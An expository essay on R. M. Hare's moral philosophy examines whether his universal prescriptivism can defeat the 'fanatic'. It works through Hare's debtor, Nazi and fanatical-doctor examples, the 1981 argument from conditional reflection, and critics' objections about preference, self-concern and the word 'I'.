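# R. M. Hare on Fanatics: Would Full Knowledge of Others' Suffering Defeat Any Ideal?

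## Hare's theory of moral judgement and the fanatic of 1963

Richard Mervyn Hare (1919–2002) was an English moral philosopher who taught at Oxford for most of his career. He set out his theory, universal prescriptivism, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981). It is a theory of what people do when they use words such as "ought", and Hare believed that people who used those words correctly and knew the facts could settle moral questions by reasoning. The obstacle was the person he called the fanatic, who prescribes an ideal for everybody even where it goes against people's interests, including his own. In 1981 Hare argued that almost any fanatic would give up the ideal if he fully grasped what its victims suffer. Whether Hare was right depends partly on logic and partly on what people are like, and his earlier theory shows the point beyond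 which logic cannot settle the question.

The Japanese army captured Hare at Singapore in 1942 and put him to work on the railway from Siam into Burma. Price (2004), in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a memoir for the British Academy, quotes a correspondent of Hare's who traced to those years "his feeling for the limits of reasonable discussion with fanatics". Price adds that if Hare took his captors for idealists of this sort, he was being generous. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare imagines himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to the railway. He describes exactly what the order will bring about, and after that, he writes, "I can only leave him to choose". In much of his later work, Hare tried to find out how far such a description can go towards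 settling the choice.

### Prescriptivity and universalizability

Hare attributed two logical features to moral judgements, and the case against the fanatic needs both.

Prescriptivity is the thesis that sincerely accepting a moral judgement commits one to an imperative, and so to a preference about what is done. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, contrasts moral judgements with factual statements. Someone who agrees that Lund is a university town in Sweden only has to believe it to be sincere. Someone who agrees that he ought to visit his sick mother also commits himself to an imperative, because "I ought to visit her" entails "Let me visit her". Hare thought it a tautology that anyone who sincerely assents to a command addressed to himself carries it out when the time comes, if he is physically and psychologically able to. He also explained desire as assent to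 an imperative, so a moral judgement expresses what the speaker wants done.

An obvious objection is that people often think they ought to do something and fail to do it. Hare first replied that such people either cannot bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense, without its prescriptive force. He returned to the problem several times, and by 1992 he allowed that different things go wrong in different cases. This may be unsatisfying, but for this report it is enough that his argument applies to people who use "ought" with its full prescriptive force.

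Universalizability is the requirement to judge alike all cases that share the same universal properties, whoever occupies which role. A universal property is one that a speaker can describe without naming any individual. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) discusses Hare's example of a chancellor who squeezes the economy because it improves Great Britain's balance of payments. If the chancellor would deny that the same reason holds for another country in the same position, he may still have a reason, but it is not a moral one. A universal principle can still be specific. "Always give true evidence on oath" is more specific than "Always tell the truth" but just as universal. People may add any number of conditions to a moral principle, as long as none of them contains a proper name.

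The requirement is weak on its own. Hare held that violating it is a logical error, not a moral one, and that no substantive moral principle follows from it. A person can make almost any moral judgement, provided he makes the same judgement in all relevantly similar cases. LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out two criticisms. Don Locke thought the thesis close to trivial, since it seems to say only that cases are alike unless they are different. Alasdair MacIntyre thought it too strong. He took up Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young Frenchman in the Second World War who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that such a person can make a moral decision for himself without prescribing it to others in the same position, and that Hare had merely written the liberal demand for a single standard into the meaning of the word "moral".

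Locke replied to MacIntyre that the young man may judge that another person in his position chose wrongly without blaming that person. That seems right, but it does not show that everyone who speaks of morality has to mean what Hare means. If MacIntyre is right about the word, some people can escape Hare's argument without misusing language. The fanatic does not need to escape it this way, however, because he accepts universalizability.

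### The debtor and his creditor

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare models moral argument with an example about debt. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The local law lets unpaid creditors have their debtors imprisoned. If B says only "I will put A into prison", he has made no moral claim, and Hare's argument does not apply to him. It applies once B claims that he ought to put A into prison.

1. B judges: "I ought to put A into prison for not paying me."
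2. By universalizability, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to put a debtor who does not pay into prison.
3. C stands to B as B stands to A. B must therefore accept that C ought to put him, B, into prison.
4. By prescriptivity, accepting this means assenting to "Let C put me into prison."
5. B does not want to go to prison and cannot sincerely assent to that. He has to withdraw the judgement he began with.

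Logic supplies only the middle step of this argument. The argument also requires the facts about who owes what to whom, B's own inclinations, above all his dislike of prison, and enough imagination for B to attend to what prison would be like for the person who goes there. As LeMasters reports, Hare claimed that these ingredients allow us to reject a moral judgement, not to arrive at one. On Hare's account, B can no longer say that he ought to imprison A, because he dislikes prison and so cannot assent to a prescription that his own principle entails. Hare did not derive an "ought" from the bare fact of that dislike.

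Hare held that his argument still applies if B owes nobody money and so has no reason to fear C. B's principle still covers the case in which he is the debtor, so it still entails "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation". B may reply that he never will be in that situation, so the imagined case does not concern him. Coetzee gives Hare's answer, which is that we want things because of something about them, and that being merely hypothetical is not, in the required sense, something about an event that could make it right or wrong. An imagined case with the same universal properties as the real one therefore calls for the same judgement.

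Hare asks B what he says now, in his own person, about a case in which he is in his victim's position, with the inclinations that people in that position have. The question is about B's present attitude to an imagined situation. Hare does not ask what B *would* say if he were A, because B could answer that A's opinions are A's business and that he himself holds no such opinion. The argument of *Moral Thinking* depends on this, though the distinction looks fussy in 1963.

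Hare thought B would most likely defend himself by finding a difference between the two cases. Perhaps A squandered the money and B was merely unlucky. Hare allowed such differences, provided that B still counts them as relevant when he imagines himself as the spendthrift and A as the creditor. Most special pleading fails this test, since people tend to pick out features that favour them and stop treating those features as relevant when somebody else has them.

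### The selfish person, the amoralist and the fanatic

The debtor argument works best against ordinary selfishness. A selfish B wants to imprison A, stay out of prison himself, and think himself justified, but he cannot have all three. If he applies "ought" to his own claim on A but not to C's claim on him, he is not using the word universally. If he admits that C ought to imprison him but is unwilling for C to do so, he is not using it prescriptively. In either case, Hare replied, B is no longer having the moral discussion he appeared to be having. He may still lock A up, but he can no longer claim to be justifying it morally.

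An amoralist openly declines to make moral judgements, and so escapes the constraints on them. Hare admitted that his argument cannot make anyone judge morally, and he did not take this back in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the freedom to stop moralizing as Hare's reason for holding that, even in his final theory, no "is" entails an "ought". But the amoralist has no moral complaint to make when somebody does to him what he does to others, and few people are willing to accept this consistently. More often, someone stops judging his own conduct but keeps judging everyone else's, and Hare would ask him what principle separates the cases.

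The fanatic makes none of these moves. Suppose B is convinced, as a matter of principle, that people who do not pay their debts belong in prison, whatever the harm to anyone. He says that he ought to imprison A. He also agrees that C ought to imprison him, and he sincerely accepts the prescription "Let C imprison me." The first four steps of the argument still hold, but the fifth fails because B accepts the prescription he was expected to reject. He has used "ought" universally and prescriptively throughout, so Hare cannot show that he has made a logical mistake.

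The difference between interests and ideals makes this possible. A person's interests, such as B's interest in staying out of prison, concern how things go for that person. An ideal is a view of how people or the world should be, held independently of anyone's interests. When B imagines changing places with A, he finds different interests in A's position, but his ideal stays the same because it never depended on which position he occupied.

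In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, the ninth chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) took fascism as the paramount case and had a liberal argue against it. Oliveira (2021), in *Fanático moral*, recounts the famous example. A Nazi holds that Jews do not fit his ideal of a good human being or a good society, and that bringing about such a society requires killing them. He then receives irrefutable proof that he and his family are Jewish. If he is consistent, he must accept that they should all go to the extermination camp. If he accepts this, he has put himself in his victims' place, as the argument required, and kept his judgement. He meets the requirement of universalizability better than the selfish debtor, who abandons his principle as soon as it counts against him.

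Oliveira notes that the fanatic's ideal need not be abominable; he is a fanatic because he imposes it uncritically and without compromise. On Hare's account, the morally good person subordinates his ideal to a principle that takes interests into account, while the fanatic lets his ideal override them. Berki (1974), in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, found this split between interest and ideal untenable and concluded that one can tell liberals from fanatics only by the substance of their beliefs. Berki has a point, since a devout person may count living by her faith among her chief interests, and it is not clear on which side of Hare's line she falls. But the example of the Nazi who consents to his own death does not depend on a sharp line, because his commitment survives the exchange of roles whether we call it an interest or an ideal.

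### What Hare conceded in 1963

Hare granted that a person can prescribe "Let me be imprisoned", or even "Let me be executed", for the sake of a principle. But he argued that someone who loathes prison more than anything else cannot sincerely say "Let me be put into prison" while he still loathes it that much. To make such prescriptions sincerely, the fanatic must be someone whose aversion to his own imprisonment or death gives way to his ideal. Inclinations can change, and such people are logically possible, but Hare doubted that there were many of them.

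His reason for the doubt was that people can easily say they would accept prison, or the camp, when they have no prospect of going there. LeMasters reports Hare's view that B is more likely to be fanatical if his role as a debtor is only hypothetical. Getting B to imagine the debtor's situation seriously might show him that his principle involves a prescription about himself that he cannot sincerely issue. Many apparent fanatics would then turn out not to have thought about being in that situation, but Hare had no further argument to offer the rest.

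Logic leaves this escape open, but Hare supposed that, given human beings as they are, very few people who saw clearly what they were doing would remain fanatics. According to Oliveira, seeing clearly in *Freedom and Reason* means knowing enough of the facts, telling real facts from evaluations presented as facts, imagining the position of those affected, and understanding what making a moral judgement commits one to. Hare thought the few remaining fanatics could do little harm by themselves, and that the great harm comes when they win over people who are not fanatics by leaving out relevant facts, spreading falsehoods, or stirring up emotions that cloud the imagination. He thought moral philosophy had a practical use here, because people who understand how moral argument works are harder to deceive.

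This is a claim about human psychology, and nothing in the analysis of "ought" supports it. Coetzee makes the same point about a white man who proposes to discriminate against a black man. The white man would not contradict himself if he prescribed that others discriminate against him in the case where he is black, but Hare thinks him unlikely to want this. That empirical generalization may well be true of most people, but it is weaker for the people who worry us, because someone who has already given up comfort, friends or safety for a cause has shown that his own interests do not settle the matter for him. Hare's account of how fanatics recruit also rests on a guess about history, that most of their followers were deceived or unimaginative and did not share the ideal.

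Hare thus believed that informed fanatics were rare almost two decades before *Moral Thinking* (1981). In that book he added an argument meant to leave such people no room to disagree. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, *Freedom and Reason* left room for moral disagreement that did not come from any mistake of logic or fact, and Hare maintained that *Moral Thinking* excluded it.

### Critical and intuitive thinking

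The later book also separates two levels of moral thinking. The profile *Richard M Hare* traces the distinction to a section of *Freedom and Reason*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1976 paper. In everyday, intuitive thinking, people rely on simple principles learned in advance, such as keeping promises and not stealing. Critical thinking uses only logic and facts, including facts about preferences, and does not appeal to moral intuitions. Hare illustrated the levels with a "prole", who can only follow simple rules, and an "archangel", who reasons critically about everything, but he meant them as roles that each of us moves between.

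Hare defends the lower level on practical grounds. The principles that critical thinking yields may be too detailed for anyone to state, let alone remember, and people who work out each case afresh are always tempted to decide in their own favour. The encyclopedia gives adultery as an example. A rule permitting it when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have better results than a flat prohibition, if people followed the rule accurately. But the rule would have worse results if applied by a womaniser who is good at making excuses. Hare therefore uses critical thinking to select the simple principles whose general acceptance leads people closest to what they would do if they could always reason critically. He also uses it to resolve conflicts between simple principles.

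At the intuitive level, Hare could agree with most people's first response to the Nazi, that mass murder is plainly wrong. But the dispute with the fanatic belongs to the critical level, where intuitions carry no authority. The Nazi has his own intuitions, perhaps from a careful upbringing, and they seem as plain to him as ours do to us. To move him, Hare could use only consistency, which the Nazi already has, and the facts, including what his victims want and how badly they want it. In 1963 Hare thought those facts would usually be enough. By 1981 he held that anyone who fully knew them would come to share the victims' preferences about what should happen to himself in their place, a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard named conditional reflection. On that basis, Hare returned to the fanatic and to the difference between the "impure" kind, whose stance depends on some failure of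 knowledge, reasoning or imagination, and the "pure" kind, who has no such failure to correct.

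## Pure and impure fanatics: what Hare claimed in 1981

"Fanaticism and Amoralism", the tenth chapter of Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), deals with two kinds of people who might resist his method of moral reasoning. Hare still had no logical argument against the amoralist and offered him only self-interested reasons to adopt morality, but he thought he had a stronger reply to the fanatic.

### What makes a fanatic pure

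An impure fanatic keeps his ideal only because of some failure in his thinking, and Oliveira lists three failures, any of which is enough. The fanatic may reason badly, for example by exempting himself from a principle he applies to everyone else. He may be wrong about relevant facts, such as what his policy will do to people or what those people want. Or he may be unable to put himself meaningfully in their place, even if he can recite the facts about them. Impure fanatics cause serious practical trouble, but they do not threaten Hare's theory, because a fanatic who overcomes the failure will probably no longer be able to prescribe his ideal sincerely.

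A pure fanatic knows the relevant facts, reasons without error, fully represents his victims' situations to himself, and still holds to his ideal. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of Hare's book, describes him as "able and willing" to think critically. A clever man who is unwilling to read reports from the camps, or to imagine being sent to one, is an impure fanatic, because he has chosen to stay ignorant.

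Oliveira and Munzer add the condition that the pure fanatic rejects the utilitarian conclusion. They mean preference utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, counting equally strong preferences equally. Munzer reports Hare's view that a pure fanatic who rejects this conclusion is "not even a theoretical possibility". But someone with full knowledge can hold to an ideal without rejecting utilitarianism if the balance of preferences happens to support the ideal. Oliveira also finds fanatics of this sort in *Moral Thinking*, and Hare's theory leaves room for them. So it is misleading to say, as Maclean (1993) does in *The Elimination of Morality*, that fanaticism was no longer even a logical possibility for Hare.

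Commentators differ on when Hare introduced the two terms. Oliveira attributes them to *Freedom and Reason*, but the passages he quotes from that book do not contain them, and Munzer presents the types of fanatic as part of Hare's 1981 vocabulary. The terms probably date from 1981, but Hare already had the idea in 1963, when he set apart the rare person who holds to his ideal "with his eyes open".

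### How an ideal became a preference

In 1963 Hare treated interests and ideals separately. On Oliveira's reading, he claimed then only that universal prescriptivism is compatible with utilitarianism, but in 1981 that it implies utilitarianism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first full statement of a tighter argument to 1972. In this argument, an ideal is a universal preference, meaning a preference about how everyone should act or live. It differs in content from a preference for staying out of prison, but its moral weight likewise depends on how many people share it and how strongly they hold it. In *Freedom and Reason*, the fanatic had seemed the opposite of an egoist because he was ready to sacrifice himself. According to the encyclopedia, the later theory makes him guilty of a kind of egoism if he lets his own ideal override other people's stronger or more widespread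 desires.

*Wrongness and Harm*, which Hare published in the same year, shows how close he had moved to utilitarianism. In it, he compares his views with those of philosophers who disagreed with him about the logic of moral concepts. He finds that both sides judge actions by their likely good or harm to people's interests, and he calls this common ground utilitarian in a broad sense.

Four years later, in "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism" (1976), Hare tried to defend utilitarianism using the logic of the moral concepts. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports Don Locke's suggestion that the later paper also contains a new appeal to prudence, on which someone who chooses a universal principle has to consider his own interests in every position to which it applies. Rønnow-Rasmussen largely agrees, but adds that this self-interest is hypothetical, because it concerns what would happen to the person in positions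 he does not occupy. Hare could therefore accuse the fanatic of imprudence for neglecting what would happen to him if he were in his victims' place.

The fanatic could answer that he has considered this and does not mind. Conditional reflection, which Hare added in 1981, is meant to rule out that answer, because it implies that anyone who fully knows what the victims want will mind. Coetzee considers this addition the most dramatic change in Hare's argument.

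*Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) attributes to Hare a strict division between a morality of interests and a morality of ideals, and concludes that his logic does not prevent anyone from becoming a fanatic. That is a fair account of *Freedom and Reason*, but by 1977 Hare was already abandoning the division.

### An argument the fanatic cannot refuse

Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, sets out the argument of 1981 step by step. Applied to a fanatic, it runs roughly as follows.

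1. To judge rationally what he ought to do, the fanatic must know the relevant facts, including how strongly each person he affects wants him to stop.
2. If he knows that a victim wants this with a certain strength, he must know that he would want it just as strongly if he were in exactly her position, with her preferences.
3. By conditional reflection, he cannot know this unless he now wants, with the same strength, that the harm should not happen to him if he were in her position.
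4. By universalizability, he must treat her actual case as he treats the imagined one. He therefore acquires a preference against harming her.
5. He acquires such a preference for each person he affects. By prescriptivity, he can sincerely say that he ought to go ahead only if, on balance, he still prefers to.

A preference utilitarian would strike the same balance. Hare concluded that a fanatic with full information and faultless logic cannot reject the result. The fanatic is not an amoralist, so he accepts the logic of "ought". In a passage Oliveira quotes, Hare writes that "if the steps really are all conceptual, he cannot refuse them".

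This is a claim about concepts, and whether it holds depends on the five steps. No survey of fanatics could establish it. Oliveira reports that most philosophers reject the thesis that universal prescriptivism implies utilitarianism. He cites Peter Singer, who was a preference utilitarian but thought a tight case for the view would need "more than the analysis of concepts".

Even if every step holds, the argument does not establish how strong anyone's preferences are. The fanatic has to count his victims' preferences at full strength alongside his own, but his own might still be stronger.

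### The fanatic's dilemma

Hare therefore presented the fanatic with a dilemma, which Maclean quotes in full. Suppose the fanatic admits that his preferences, including those based on his moral convictions, are weaker than those of the people he will harm. If he fully represents their preferences to himself, he will acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to him if he were in their place. These outweigh his ideal, so he gives up the universal prescription that his plan requires and is no longer a fanatic.

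Suppose instead the fanatic claims that his preferences, together with those of people who think like him, are so strong and unalterable that they would still prevail. If that is true, critical thinking supports his prescription. Hare says that such a person does not need to be a fanatic, since he is "only a person with fantastically strong preferences". In both cases the fanatic ends up agreeing with the utilitarian.

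The fanatic could avoid the dilemma by becoming an amoralist. He could also, as Rønnow-Rasmussen explains, restrict himself to judgements of indifference, denying both that he ought to do the thing and that he ought not to do it. Hare allowed both moves, but they are of little use to a fanatic, who, as Oliveira observes, wants to impose a moral view, not to stop having one. For example, a Nazi who says only that he has no duty either way has given up his ideal.

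A more natural reply is that the ideal should prevail because it is true, regardless of how strongly anyone feels about it. Hare would not accept this, because he held that moral convictions, like all prescriptions, express preferences in a wide sense. Oliveira argues that the fanatic is inconsistent unless he appeals to objective moral facts. He imagines a group, the Betas, who persuade the Alphas to stop enslaving them because slavery is unjust. The Betas then go on enslaving the Gammas, who make the same argument to them. The Betas must either violate universalizability or claim that it is objectively right for them to enslave others and objectively wrong for others to enslave them. Oliveira's argument works well against group selfishness, but not against a fanatic who accepts for himself whatever he does to others, because that fanatic is consistent without appealing to moral facts.

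The dilemma also raises a problem that Hare's earlier position did not have. In 1963 he had no further argument to offer an informed fanatic who consented to his own death. In 1981 he had to say that such a man is right if his preferences are strong enough. Maclean calls this a hollow victory. A fanatic who loses the argument loses only because he was not fanatical enough. He could have won by caring more about exterminating Jews, without changing what he advocates. Hare might reply that nobody can simply decide to want something more than many other people want to live. That is probably true, but it only explains why Hare would seldom have to apply the second half of the dilemma, which remains just as awkward.

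Hare allowed that someone's fanatical preferences could outweigh everyone else's, but he thought such people very unlikely to exist. If he is right, the fanatics we actually meet have the weaker preferences and are impure, meaning that they could not keep their ideals if they reasoned well and fully represented what their victims want. This conclusion also depends on the conceptual claim that no one can know another person's preferences completely and remain unmoved. If someone could, real fanatics might be pure even though their preferences were comparatively weak.

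Hare's empirical claim in 1981 differs slightly from the one he made in 1963. In 1963 he was guessing how many people would knowingly accept prison or death for an ideal, and there have been a fair number of martyrs. In 1981 a willingness to die is not enough. The ideal has to outweigh the preferences of everyone it harms, so exceptions should be much rarer.

### The Nazi

Hare used the Nazi as an example again in *Moral Thinking*, and a Nazi could easily be an impure fanatic. A man who believes that Jews are conspiring to destroy Germany is wrong about the facts. If he would plead for an exception on learning that his own grandparents were Jewish, he is making a logical mistake. An official who knows how many people are on his lists, but has no sense of what deportation is like for them, fails to represent their situation.

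The Nazi of 1963, who agrees to go to the extermination camp with his family, is harder to classify. His consent shows that he applies his principle consistently. But he may be picturing himself going there as a convinced Nazi who believes that his death serves a purpose, and the people he sends there have no such belief. To represent one of them fully, he has to imagine being in that person's position with that person's desires and beliefs, including the wish to live and to see the children live. On Hare's account, he will then want just as strongly not to be sent to the camp if he were in that position. His racial ideal still counts, but only as one man's preference. If it does not outweigh all the preferences on the other side and he still persists, he must be an impure fanatic.

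The fanatic might point out that other people share his ideal, and Hare counts their preferences too. Oliveira suggests that only the preferences of pure fanatics should count, because impure fanatics would presumably abandon the ideal once they understood their mistakes, though he finds Hare unclear on this. Hare thought that fanatical movements recruit by deceiving people. If Oliveira is right, such a movement adds far less weight to the ideal than the size of its membership suggests.

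### The fanatical doctor

In Hare's second example, the fanatic has an ideal that most people respect. A doctor has a patient who will die at once without intensive care. With intensive care, the patient will suffer a great deal and die within a month or so anyway. The doctor believes his job obliges him to prolong every patient's life as far as he can, however much the patient suffers.

Hare thought it an excellent principle for doctors to save lives when they can. Critical thinking would select both this simple principle and that of preventing suffering for everyday use. The doctor is a fanatic because he insists on saving life even where critical thinking would put preventing suffering first. Other people may not press him to reconsider. Lebon remarks that in such cases society can give people extra reasons to do what Hare's theory counts as wrong.

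Hare then has the archangel, who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly, help the doctor think critically. The archangel conveys to him the full extent of the patient's suffering, and the doctor acquires a preference that he should not suffer like that if he were the patient. Until then the doctor was an impure fanatic. He now has two conflicting preferences, and the stronger one determines what he ought to do. If the preference acquired from the patient is stronger, he ought to withhold treatment. But Hare admits that the doctor's aversion to letting a patient die might be so strong that the doctor would suffer more by stopping treatment than the patient would if it continued. In that case the doctor ought to continue.

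Hare was not content with this result. He pointed out that the doctor can change his attitude in a way that the patient cannot change his suffering, and suggested that the doctor should do so. Maclean objects that Hare is not entitled to suggest this, because in critical thinking only the strength of preferences and the number of people who have them count, not their content. Munzer raises the related problem that the more Hare stresses people's freedom to prefer what they prefer, subject to universalizability, the harder it becomes for him to criticise anyone's preferences as irrational.

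Hare could answer Maclean without ranking preferences by their content. If the doctor lost his aversion, he could let the patient die without being distressed, and the outcome would satisfy more preferences overall. However, this is a reason to change whichever preference is easier to change. Maclean notes that a patient can come to see suffering as something he must endure, so if a patient were easier to persuade than his doctor, Hare's reasoning would favour persuading the patient.

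In the end Hare said we need not worry about the case. He thought it "pretty fantastic" to suppose that a medical team could want to continue treatment more strongly than the patient and his sympathisers wanted the suffering to end. Maclean replies that the case is not fantastic. Richard Lamerton, in a book on the care of the dying, had to argue that physicians have no duty to preserve life at any cost, which would have been unnecessary if everybody agreed.

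Lamerton's book is good evidence that such doctors exist, but Hare did not deny that. He claimed that their convictions would not outweigh their patients' suffering once they fully represented it to themselves. The doctors Lamerton had in mind may never have done so, but Hare gives no independent evidence that they hadn't. A doctor who has spent years among dying patients does not obviously lack facts or imagination. If he still insists on treatment, the main reason for calling him impure is that, on Hare's theory, he would have changed his mind if he had fully represented their suffering.

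## What it takes to know another person's suffering

Hare's verdict on the doctor depends on a demanding standard of knowledge. A doctor may be able to describe a patient's symptoms, predict how they will get worse, and agree that in the patient's place he would beg for them to end. By Hare's standard, he still does not know what the suffering is like unless he has acquired a matching preference of his own.

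### Two propositions about preference

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare connects two propositions:

- If I were in that situation, I would prefer x to happen, with strength S.
- I now prefer, with strength S, that x happen if I were in that situation.

"Would prefer" describes a hypothetical preference, one a person would have if he were in the situation. "Now prefer" describes a conditional preference, one he already has about what should happen to him there. The two can differ, as in Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of a man who wants his family's safety put before his own if they are ever in danger, but who might find, when the time came, that he wanted more to save himself.

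Hare claims that nobody can know the hypothetical preference, "and what that would be like", without also having the conditional preference. He calls this a conceptual truth, "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". Gibbard named this principle conditional reflection. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) spells out that the two preferences must match in both direction and strength.

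Suppose a man who dislikes opera fully represents to himself the situation of a woman who longs to hear Verdi's *Rigoletto*. According to Hare's principle, he now wants *Rigoletto* to be played for him in the case where he is in her situation and has her tastes. He does not come to like opera, and he need not want to hear any this evening.

A stronger preference can also outweigh the acquired one. Coetzee describes a dentist whose patient wants the drilling to stop. A dentist who fully represents this will come to want the drilling to stop if he were in the patient's place. But he may want even more for the dentist to carry on in that case, because otherwise he would have toothache later. So a fanatic does not refute the principle merely by wanting to go ahead after considering his victims.

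### Why Hare starts with suffering

Hare's argument for the principle begins with suffering, which he distinguishes from pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people could be indifferent to a pain if it was slight or if they had had a prefrontal lobotomy. But he thought suffering includes a desire to escape it, though other desires may be stronger. Coetzee adds that, for Hare, people who said they were suffering but didn't mind would contradict themselves.

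Hare extends this to suffering that someone only thinks about. Suppose a man due to have an operation without anaesthetic tomorrow says he knows exactly what it will be like and does not care whether it happens. Most of us would suspect that he has not taken it in. He may be picturing something much milder, or repeating what the surgeon told him without picturing anything. Similarly, Hare thinks that someone who claims to know what a victim is going through, but does not mind the prospect of going through it in her position, has not grasped what it is like for her.

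This is persuasive, but it does not follow from the definition of suffering. If suffering includes minding it, anyone who accurately imagines suffering must imagine minding it. But imagining a desire is different from having one. Someone who has just eaten a large meal can imagine being ravenous without wanting food. He probably does want to be fed if he is ever that hungry, and this conditional preference is all that Hare's principle requires. But he has it because he cares what happens to him. A severely depressed man might imagine the hunger just as accurately and not care whether anyone would feed him.

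Rabinowicz therefore describes conditional reflection as an expression of self-concern, which any well-integrated person is supposed to have. The patient who shrugs off tomorrow's operation may lack self-concern rather than knowledge. Hare has to rule out this possibility and also show that a person's self-concern extends to the imagined case in which he is somebody else. He tries to do both with a claim about the word "I".

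### The prescriptive "I"

Hare suggests that "I" is "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". When someone calls a person "I", he picks that person out and also expresses a special concern that the person's preferences be satisfied. In thinking of the man about to go to the dentist as myself, I already want him not to suffer there. Hare says the same about imagined cases. A camp commander who supposes that he is one of the prisoners thereby wants that prisoner's preferences to be satisfied, other things being equal.

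Hare had always denied that anyone could derive a prescription from facts alone. It is a fact that the prisoner wants to live, and if knowing this were enough to make the commander want the same for himself in the prisoner's place, Hare would seem to have derived a prescription from a fact. He tries to avoid this by arguing that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so the thought "if I were that prisoner" already contains a prescription.

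The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how fully I must adopt another person's preferences when I suppose that I am that person. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo. If supposing that I am Napoleon meant fully adopting his preferences, I could not prescribe that he lose in the case where I am Napoleon, and so could not prescribe that all men like him should lose. Nobody could then prescribe universally against anyone's wishes. Hare needs a weaker kind of identification, in which I give Napoleon's preferences only the weight that their strength deserves. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that he can prove, from the logic of "ought" and "I", that people who use these words must identify with others to exactly that degree.

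Rønnow-Rasmussen has two further objections. One draws on an earlier dispute in which the philosopher John Searle pointed out that saying "This is good" commends something, but saying "If this is good, then so-and-so" does not. Hare agreed, and held that a prescriptive word in an if-clause does not by itself prescribe anything. But "If I were in her situation, I would want it to stop" is also a conditional. By Hare's account, then, someone can entertain it without prescribing anything, even if "I" is a prescriptive word.

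The other objection, which Rønnow-Rasmussen credits to the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, is that people could separate the two elements in the meaning of "I" and use the word purely descriptively. Hare had recommended this move himself. When his opponents claimed that certain descriptive words commit a speaker to certain attitudes, he answered that we can always start using an evaluative word purely as a description. A fanatic who used "I" this way could agree that he would want the killing to stop if he were his victim, yet remain unmoved.

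Hare could perhaps answer the objection about if-clauses by revising his theory of what speakers do when they prescribe, but the objection about separating the two elements is harder to answer. If the concern comes from a convention about the word "I", the unmoved fanatic has changed his vocabulary and need not have missed any fact about his victims. Hare could reply that hardly anyone can think of agony as his own without feeling concern about it. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the concern is part of the meaning of "I", as his argument requires.

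Even Elstein (2013), a committed defender of Hare, thinks our moral concepts alone are too weak a foundation for universalizability. He argues in *Prescriptions and Universalizability* that it is an unavoidable condition of being an agent, hoping to answer critics who ask why anyone should keep to our moral concepts when others are available. The same question arises about the word "I". To answer it, Hare would have to show that a person who plans and acts cannot avoid caring about the people he imagines being, whatever words he uses.

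### What "I might be Napoleon" can mean

Hare also assumes that people can coherently suppose themselves to be somebody else. C. C. W. Taylor, whose criticism Rønnow-Rasmussen reports, distinguished this from imagining what one would feel in another person's circumstances and from imagining what that person felt. Smith can do both of these with Napoleon, but Hare asks him to imagine *being* Napoleon, with all of Napoleon's beliefs and desires. Taylor argued that this is impossible because no state of affairs would count as Smith's being Napoleon.

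Hare replied that "I", unlike a proper name, implies almost no properties of whatever it refers to. "Smith" does imply certain properties, so "Smith has all of Napoleon's properties" may well be a contradiction. Hare pointed out that if someone put a sign saying "I am hot" on a stove, everyone would understand what "I" referred to. A speaker can therefore suppose "I have all of Napoleon's properties" without contradicting himself.

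Zeno Vendler, a philosopher of language, thought that this reply conflated two things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was prepared to allow that "I" is a bare pointing word, or nearly so, but it does not follow that "I" names a bare subject that could have been Napoleon or anyone else. The philosopher J. David Velleman quotes an earlier argument of Vendler's that, in imagining being Ronald Reagan, he could not be imagining that he and Reagan were one man, because that is plainly impossible and nobody can imagine such a thing. Velleman notes that Bruce Aune disagreed, since Aune thought that people can imagine such an identity if they disregard the facts that would spoil the illusion, such as the century they live in.

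Vendler accepted that people can imagine being someone else. He thought they do this by constructing the other person's experiences in imagination. In a passage quoted by Rabinowicz, he describes this by saying "I merely switch perspectives" on the world. The situation and the people in it stay the same.

In his reply, Hare said that he did not believe in an immaterial self of the kind Descartes described. But he still held that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, although the same universal descriptions would be true of both. He allowed that he could also suppose himself to be a mountain or a tree, though it would be pointless because he could not care what happened to him then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Hare usually showed more common sense than this, but that his theory left him little choice.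 A universal principle about how to treat men like Napoleon threatens my interests only if there is some possible situation in which I am such a man.

Rabinowicz argues that Vendler's account harms Hare's case, though Vendler thought it would help. Most people's self-concern is for the particular person they actually are, not for an empty point of view that could belong to anybody. So if conditional reflection expresses self-concern and Vendler is right, a fanatic who imagines being his victim imagines her life from the inside, but the particular person he cares about does not become the victim. His self-concern does not extend to her, and he need not acquire her preferences. If Vendler is wrong, the fanatic does have a situation of his own to worry about, but Hare must still explain how a preference about an imagined situation can conflict with one about the real situation.

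As the fanatic takes on his victim's character more completely, he comes closer to meeting Hare's standard of full representation but has less reason to regard the person he imagines as himself. It is hard to see how Hare could easily avoid this problem.

### Facts, distress and sympathy

Fully representing another person's suffering requires more than factual knowledge, but it does not supply new facts. Hare warned that imagination is a common source of error, since people can easily imagine experiences that others do not have. We have to learn what others feel from what they tell us and from the similarity of their bodies and circumstances to ours. Hare did not claim to have refuted the sceptic who doubts that other people have experiences at all, and he reasonably thought such doubt was no special problem for his theory.

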